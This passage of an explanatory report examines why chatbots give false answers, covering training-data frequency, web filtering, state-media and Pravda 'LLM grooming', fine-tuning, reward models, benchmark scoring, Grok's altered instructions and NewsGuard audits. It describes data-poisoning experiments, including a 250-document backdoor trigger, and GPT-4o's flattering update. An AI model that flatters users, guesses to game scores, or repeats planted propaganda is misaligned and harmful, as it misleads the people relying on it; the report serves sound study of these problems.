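where F(x) is the chance of a correct answer about a fact that appears x times. L₀ is an error rate that no amount of repetition removes, x₀ sets the starting point, and α expresses how quickly a given model learns. They found L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88, and α = 0.12 for their best model. On this curve the model is right 12% of the time about a fact it has never met, through lucky or informed guesses. One appearance raises that to 19%, a hundred to 49% and a thousand to 62%. Each further gain takes many more repetitions than the last, so a fact known from a single obituary starts far behind.

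*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same upward trend across languages and from early in training. Both results are correlations, and frequent facts may be easier for other reasons, such as text about famous subjects containing more clues. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. Its researchers trained existing models further on short sentences linking people with institutions. They kept the people and the number of sentences per person fixed, and varied only how often an institution appeared with a person who would be the wrong answer to a later question. The more often the two appeared together, the more the institution's name in the question shifted the model towards that wrong answer. The direction of the effect was stable, but it was about ten times larger in a Ministral model than in a Llama one.

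A model can learn this kind of association even if its training data contains no false sentences. This could explain the accusation against the German journalist, though nobody has shown that it does.

Larger models do better on rare facts. When Christoph and colleagues roughly doubled the size of each model design, scores rose by 2 to 4 percentage points on the less frequent facts, with no consistent change on the frequent ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested a far wider range of sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Li argues that better model design cannot reduce the storage that arbitrary facts need. A founding year between 1500 and 2025, for example, needs about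 nine bits, and earlier research estimated that models store two to four bits per parameter. Newer models showed no clear improvement on such facts over older models of the same size.

Bigger models have usually also been trained on more text, so Li's line partly reflects the amount of training data. Size also has limits, since even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work by a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

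### Experiments on filtering

Developers routinely filter web text before training, but most standard filters are not designed to detect falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues tested five filters on a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One kept English pages, one removed repetitive text and one required a few common English words. The other two were stricter and combined such rules. The strictest also used a quality classifier and kept only 2.1% of the sample, but a well-written conspiracy theory could still pass all five.

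Mohri and colleagues' main result was that filtering eventually stopped helping. They trained models of many sizes on the unfiltered sample, about 670 million tokens, and on each filtered version. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text gave a lower prediction loss than every filtered version after enough passes through the data. In the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it never caught up with most of the filtered versions. Even adding pages with shuffled words helped the larger models. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can handle the junk separately from the good text.

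The researchers extrapolated from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, so their result is a forecast at today's scale. They estimate that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would produce better models than a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to matter when compute is limited. *TBDFiltering* (2026) supports this. Gemma 3 models trained on a filtered selection of 172 billion tokens from web datasets did better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection of the same size.

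Both experiments measure the wrong thing for misinformation, because prediction loss and general benchmarks can improve while a model keeps repeating a particular myth. Mohri and colleagues accept that a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital, but argue that such text is rare. To check, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model sort them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics the figures were 2.80 and 0.23, and for world religions they found no contradicting pages.

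This is useful evidence that the web is mostly right about exam subjects, but the check did not cover vaccines, elections or the private lives of named people, where the results might be quite different. It also used pages from before 2023, when the web held less AI-written text. Planted falsehoods are a further problem, because whoever plants them can make them look like good text.

### How often current models are wrong

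Error rates on tests of factual recall without web search vary widely with the difficulty of the questions and whether a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of a test by an independent evaluator of AI models, contains difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. A net score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals.

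The most accurate model listed, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition suggests, the model was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. By the same calculation, it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers but also over four times as many wrong ones. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

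How a question is asked matters just as much. SimpleQA Verified contains 1,000 short factual questions, chosen partly because earlier models found them hard. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on it rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction to guess, and refusals fell from 15% on average to under 1%. Accuracy measured with that instruction shows how much a model can recall, but the error rate will overstate how often the model would mislead a user who had not asked for guesses.

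Some tests also mark correct answers as errors because their answer keys are out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found cases in which a model's answer matched current web results and the official answer did not.

False answers also turn up in ordinary use, as when software developers ask models for code and the code calls for packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined about 40,000 responses from each of five models and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of the package names were invented, depending on the model. The lowest rate in a 2024 study was 3.59%, so the best result had not improved in two years, although the 2026 group included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

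These rates do not show where the errors came from. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave a model the original passage up to the name or date being tested, to see whether it had stored the fact at all. Then they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first show and which band first played at that club. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it was usually right on all four questions.

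Larger models stored many more of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share stored rose from 15% at one billion parameters to 77% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98%, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered at once, and 11–12% when they first generated intermediate reasoning. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those.

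That qualifies the idea that some facts are too rare to learn, at least for subjects with a Wikipedia page. Li's work on obscure researchers suggests that models still fail to store facts about subjects that no encyclopedia covers. For GPT-5.2, Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the failures to facts that the model had stored but could not recall. A developer could not have prevented those failures by removing false pages from the training data.

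## Propaganda, poisoned pages and other bad sources in training data

A false web page can influence a model's training only if it gets through a series of choices, most of which the developer makes. C4, the web collection behind the one training-data incident in Hadan and colleagues' study, illustrates these choices well because its makers published their rules and outsiders have examined the result.

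### From web page to model

Google researchers released C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, in 2019. They started with everything Common Crawl's crawler had collected that April and used software to reduce each page to plain text. The software then applied rules that, like most standard filters, do not test for truth. It kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and it removed very short pages, pages that did not seem to be in English, and pages containing any word from a public list of obscene terms. Where the same three sentences occurred more than once, it kept one copy.

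Removing duplicates limits what a propagandist can gain by copying. An article that 500 sites reprint word for word may appear only once in the training text, but 500 paraphrases of it can all stay. Developers also choose how widely to search for copies, and those who built FineWeb, a newer and much larger collection, compared pages only within each crawl. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Only 58 million were distinct, so each appears about twice on average.

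The developer next decides how much each source should count. For the first LLaMA models, in 2023, Meta drew 15% of the training text from C4 and 4.5% from Wikipedia. Wikipedia is far smaller, so the largest models went through it about two and a half times and through C4 about once. An error on Wikipedia had more chances to influence the model than the same error on an ordinary page. Text in small languages often gets extra weight too. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. The developers repeated their 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian to make 22.9 billion, but used their English text only once.

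### What auditors found in C4

Google trained its T5 models on C4, a collection of web text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in C4. The largest single source was Google's patent site, where some of the text was machine-translated. They also found pages from US military websites and questions from tests that researchers use to evaluate language models. In 2023 the *Washington Post* ranked the roughly 15 million websites in C4 by how much text each supplied. The Russian state broadcaster RT came 65th and the far-right site Breitbart 159th.

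The audits showed that C4's filtering was crude. The filter's list of obscene words excluded about 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6% of those in white American English. Only about 31% of the excluded documents that Dodge and colleagues examined were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, health or law. Neither audit measured how much of C4 is false or traced a false answer to a page in it.

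Developers have since changed their methods and disclosed less about them. In its July 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta said it gave extra weight to the most factual sources to reduce hallucinations, but it did not name those sources, although it had named the sources used for the first LLaMA. In its GPT-4 report a few months earlier, OpenAI withheld how it built its dataset, citing competition and safety. Some laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but researchers would need more than a summary to repeat the C4 audits on a leading commercial model.

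*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that within about a year, site owners had closed more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in the C4 dataset to AI crawlers. Developers who respect these restrictions lose many reputable publishers, while propagandists have good reason to keep their sites open to crawlers.

### How much planted text it takes

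In controlled tests of data poisoning, researchers deliberately add false text to a model's training data to learn how bad pages affect the model.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to ordinary misinformation. The researchers replaced small parts of a standard training corpus with articles containing false medical claims, trained models from scratch, and had clinicians judge the output without knowing which model it came from. In one test they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content from a 4-billion-parameter model by 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

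In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more documents to affect a larger model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. In their main experiment, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a rare trigger phrase appeared. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

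This result is alarming for security, but it does not show that 250 web pages can teach a model a false claim. If a trigger phrase occurs only in the planted documents, every training passage that contains it continues in the planted way, however large the rest of the corpus is. A false claim about vaccines has to compete with everything else that people have written about vaccines. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 passages that answer a question correctly and an attacker adds 250 that answer it falsely. The false share is about 0.25%, and it falls to about 0.025% if the developer collects ten times as much clean text. Since a model's probabilities tend to follow such shares, the number of documents needed to change the model's answer should grow with the corpus. That number could still be small for a subject that almost nobody has written about.

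Alber and colleagues' models needed no trigger, so their result is better evidence about false answers. But the effect was much weaker than a reliable switch to gibberish, and the models were tiny by current standards.

Both teams put the planted text directly into the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get it past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that outsiders add to ordinary websites, and points out that the usual filters screen whole documents for low-quality or unnatural text, so they were not designed to catch a short insertion in an otherwise genuine page.

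### State media and answers by language

Governments publish far more text than any of these experiments used, and that text can influence models even if no official had AI in mind. The most thorough evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports six linked studies, five of them about China. The studies mostly measured how favourable answers were to a government, rather than whether they were true.

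The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official study app. They then searched CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

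Outsiders cannot search the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorized. When given the first half of a phrase distinctive of state-coordinated text, the models completed it 3% to almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on current models and found much higher rates.

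To test cause and effect, the researchers further trained Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in normal training, because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese and received all the new text in one block at the end.

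If state media influence commercial models through training, the models' answers should differ by language, and they did. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, after both sets had been translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and saw no difference on questions that were not about China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. Messing found the same pattern in current models, with a correlation of −0.89.

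The comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of state media from the effect of everything else people write, or avoid writing, under censorship. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies is decisive on its own. The retraining experiment shows that scripted news *can* shift a model, and the differences by language fit that explanation, but we don't know how much of the shift in commercial models comes from scripted news.

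Language also matters because state media's share of the web varies widely between languages. Li and colleagues put it at 0.36% of FineWeb's English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Among those pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%, with the last steep rise coming after independent publishers began to block crawlers. Because state media's overall share fell, multiplying the figures shows that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. The 93% figure uses labels from 2025, which count the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With labels from 2022, it would be 82%.

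By contrast, state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur web text in the multilingual collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian, mostly from controlled outlets. A high share is not always a sign of propaganda. State media supply 6.8% of the Māori text, all from independent public broadcasters.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, concludes that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models, a tactic known as LLM grooming. DFRLab found Pravda pages in the Common Crawl web archive and signs that models had taken in some of the content. However, developers may still filter out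 archived pages before training. DFRLab had earlier reported, in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), that Wikipedia articles cited the network, so its claims may also enter a source that developers weight heavily.

Public concern began with NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The company, which rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They selected 13 prompts, put them to four chatbots repeatedly from two countries, and collected 416 answers.

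Later audits covered other topics and types of question. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) used neutral and slanted questions about the war in Ukraine. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos checked 3,000 answers for claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on subjects that pro-Kremlin sites cover but mainstream media do not. The largest of these audits, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

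| Audit | Questions about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false stories from Pravda sites | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 pro-Kremlin claims, in English | 5% supported the claim; 8% linked to Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine, in five languages | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
| Demos, via InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim; 52% refuted it |
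| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | An election, in three languages | Cited hostile-state sources: 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

The audits' figures differ partly because they counted different things. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim in order to warn against it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true in 28% and Mistral Large in 48%. Those are roughly 20% and 34% of all the answers GDI examined, still high but much closer to the Demos figure.

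The choice of questions explains much of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers with links to Pravda sites. Of these, 14 came from prompts taken from NewsGuard and 20 from prompts about obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories. None came from the three prompts about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked. Slanted wording matters too. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

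Alyukov and colleagues attribute their result to data voids, which are subjects with few credible sources, so a search returns whatever is available. They contrast this with deliberate grooming, but the two explanations overlap. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI had not happened. Mainstream media had no reason to report on a non-event, so almost everything a search could find came from the Russian side. Inventing an event can therefore create a data void, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial.

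Their figures give another reason for caution about blaming Pravda. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link as support. Google's Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot, usually in answers that did not endorse the claim. Counting links to the network would therefore have wrongly identified Copilot, rather than Gemini, as the chatbot that most often supported false claims.

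In the Latvian audit, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so scarcity does not explain the results. The answers that cited them were generally factual. Exposure depended on the language of the question, and a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election found a similar exposure of 20.9% in Russian. Maristany de las Casas saw little effect of language, but that test covered only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Pravda itself was rarely cited in either audit, with two links in all for Maristany de las Casas and 1% of hostile citations in Latvia. Most of the hostile citations in Latvia were to openly Russian state media and institutions, though the answers rarely identified them as state-affiliated.

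### Training or retrieval

These audits are mainly evidence about retrieval. When Mistral Large wrote that Russia had taken Volnoye "as of August 2026", the claim was only weeks old and almost certainly came from a web search. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. In Li and colleagues' experiment on territorial disputes, giving a model a country's state media as search results moved its answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. To show that Pravda had changed a model through training, an auditor would have to turn search off and compare models trained with and without Pravda's pages.

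Incident records blur the distinction between training data and retrieved data. NewsGuard's report describes an attack on "the retrieved data" of chatbots. The AI Incident Database's summary of the same incident, on a *John Mark Dougan* page that also lists related Russian operations, describes a tactic that "manipulates AI training data". Anyone using that summary to classify the incident by cause would count it as a case of bad training data, although the audit behind it cannot show that training data was the cause.

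"Project 2026" is a similar plan by the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 leaked files that describe imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. A planning document for Germany mentions 200,000 web pages and a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, assumes the leak is genuine, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*.

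The files are good evidence of intent, and some of the work was real. Baker and Bengani used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's system existed. They also found three imitation encyclopedias about Armenia, which the hosting company suspended in June 2026. But a contractor's targets are partly a sales pitch, and the files contain no measurements of whether any chatbot's answers changed. The OECD's monitor nevertheless classifies the project as an incident in which harm has already occurred. Its AI-generated summary, *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites*, describes the campaign as "directly influencing AI outputs".

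### What filters can remove

The easiest filter to apply is a blocklist of websites. It works well against a network whose addresses are known, such as Pravda, and Bergmanis and colleagues used blocklists for Tilde's model. But it misses text that has been copied to other sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state text came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the text in place. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had people label documents from search results for support of Russian propaganda. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported it, because mainstream sites carried such content too.

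A developer can use software to classify the text instead. The best language model that Tonneau and colleagues tested scored 0.73 on F1, a measure that combines the share of propaganda a filter catches with the share of flagged documents that are propaganda. If both shares were equal, the filter would miss 27% of the propaganda, and 27% of the documents it flagged would not be propaganda. Smaller models often classified documents *about* a propaganda claim as supporting it. A filter with that fault would delete fact-checks from training data along with the falsehoods they correct.

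Tilde's developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text after applying their blocklists, so they used software to sort the text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. It must also have removed accurate Russian writing on the same subjects, which a model needs to answer questions about them. The loss could be larger in a small language. Deleting controlled state media from the Uyghur collection would remove about a tenth of its text, by Li and colleagues' figures.

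Planted falsehoods can read like good writing, so Alber and colleagues also checked their models' output against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, but their published scores imply that about one in five alarms was false. It also works only in fields where someone has already compiled the right answers, which is rarely true of news.

Cleaning the training data does not affect the pages a chatbot fetches later. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reported that most chatbots Reporters Without Borders examined gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, although the EU had blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022. GDI tried excluding 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only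 one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 and 13 of 34, too few to show whether the list affected what users were told.

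## False answers caused by tuning, instructions and web search

After pretraining, the developer decides which facts to teach in fine-tuning, which answers to reward, what standing instructions to write and which web pages to trust. Each decision can cause false answers that better pretraining data would not have prevented.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often fine-tune a model on questions paired with correct answers, some of which contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Teaching it these facts can damage what it already knows, as Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues showed in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

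Researchers took simple questions based on Wikipedia, such as the capital of a country, and picked out those that a small Qwen model always answered correctly and those that it never did. They trained the model on 8,000 of each kind, then tested it on other questions that it had always got right before training. In the first one or two passes through the examples, the model learned the question-and-answer format and scored as high as 93% on the test. Then it began to learn the unfamiliar facts, and its score fell to 78%. A copy trained only on familiar facts ended at about 96%.

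Fact-checking the fine-tuning data would not have prevented the harm, which came from accurate answers. An earlier paper, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, and that their false answers increase linearly as they learn these facts.

One explanation is that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the relevant information. If so, any unfamiliar facts should do the same damage. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places. After learning that a made-up city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model retained almost all of its earlier facts, even after learning a million new ones. The result suggests that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored,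 and also counts against the idea that the model had run out of storage capacity.

The effect was smaller with ordinary fine-tuning data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, the model's factual accuracy was 7.4 percentage points below its peak but only 2.6 below where it had started. Developers can avoid most of the loss by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier outputs, which reduced the 15-point fall in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment to about two points. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown how many of a commercial chatbot's errors arise this way.

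### Rewarding answers that people like

To make use of people's judgements about pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. As in pretraining, the formula contains no term for truth. Accuracy affects the score only if raters notice errors, and a rater who has never heard of a court case cannot easily tell whether a summary of it is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their choices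 favours detailed fabrication.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its explanation concerns excessive agreement, not a measured rise in factual errors.

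Training on preferences can also make a model more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this training has reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The result depends largely on what the raters can check and what the developer asks them to value.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors still allows a finished chatbot to answer "I don't know". They argue that chatbots guess instead because most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

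Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × k.

Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer, and a correct answer scores one point while abstaining scores zero. If errors carry no penalty, the expected score for answering is 0.6, so the model should answer. It should answer even at 5% confidence, because a guess can never lower the score. If each error loses three points, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. In general, if each error loses k points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

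The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 30, the first abstains, while the second guesses and gets six right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the second model wins 76 to 70, despite giving 24 false answers. If each false answer also loses three points, the first model still scores 70, but the second scores 76 − 72 = 4.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that another specialised hallucination test would change much, since developers would still compete on the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the instructions, so that the required level of confidence is clear. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it by retraining a commercial model under new scoring rules. Scoring can affect a model only if its developer trains or selects it for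 high scores, and a penalty helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

### Instructions that push a viewpoint

A developer can change a chatbot's answers in minutes by editing its standing instructions (system instructions). The best-known examples, from 2025, involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking for approval, and the company removed it.

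On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In one, described in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported the company's statement that the change had bypassed its code review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

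Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. The company had by then published Grok's system instructions, which let outsiders check for later changes.

In July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed a software update that was live for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct". xAI said the update, not the underlying language model, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

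The cause is clearer in these cases than for most false answers, because an instruction is a short text that people can read. The company can also remove it and see whether the behaviour stops. xAI is the only source for who wrote the May instruction and why, and it had an interest in blaming an unnamed employee.

### Search that trusts poor pages

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results, advised adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Readers traced the advice to a nearly identical joke posted on the forum Reddit 11 years earlier. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that some summaries had included sarcastic forum posts, and mentioned the glue advice. Google then limited the use of satire and of users' posts in answers that offer advice. The matching joke and Google's account suggest that the error came from text retrieved by web search,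 though readers could not see what the software had fetched.

How false information reached chatbots' answers is better documented in a case from the 2026 US midterm elections. On 20 October the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating its surveys. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, had been collecting chatbots' answers about 63 close races since July, and searched them for the firm's numbers. Its *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 answers, covering 15 of the races, quoted a Wedgewood poll. None cited the firm's own website, but all except 72 cited at least one of eight sites that compile polls from many firms.

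Copilot gave 298 of the 869 answers, ChatGPT 258 and Gemini only 13, so developers' choices probably made some difference. But professional aggregators, including the *New York Times*'s, had also accepted the fake polls, so a chatbot that cited an aggregator before the admission was using a source that a careful reader might well have trusted. The 869 answers are only about 0.6% of the 151,872 in the collection.

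Even when a search finds good pages, the answer may not match them. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of these claims had no citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

### Audits of answers about the news

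NewsGuard has been auditing chatbots since 2024. In each round, its analysts test 10 or 11 leading chatbots on false claims from its database. They word some questions neutrally, some as if the claim were true, and some as requests from a person who wants to spread it. The results below come from two NewsGuard reports, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The share of debunked claims in the two August rounds was calculated by subtraction.

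| Round | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard emphasised that chatbots' rate of false claims had nearly doubled in a year. It blamed web search, which let them answer the nearly one in three questions they had previously declined but also exposed them to unreliable pages. Because they were answering more questions, the share of claims they debunked also rose.

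The share of answers that were false, excluding refusals, is a fairer measure of accuracy. It fell from 26% in August 2024 to 21% in July 2025, then rose to 35% in August 2025. Refusals had almost disappeared by July, so a drop in refusals cannot explain the rise a month later. A more likely reason is that each round uses only a few claims (ten in the 2026 rounds), and some are harder to debunk than others.

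The rate of false answers also varied widely between chatbots. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Inflection's Pi in 57%, according to Euronews (2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported an average of a little over 28% in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May, but its announcement of that round didn't include an overall rate.

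In a separate experiment in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories from China, Iran and Russia or their allies. NewsGuard supplied the stories, and researchers from both organisations wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added a caution only in the sixth paragraph.

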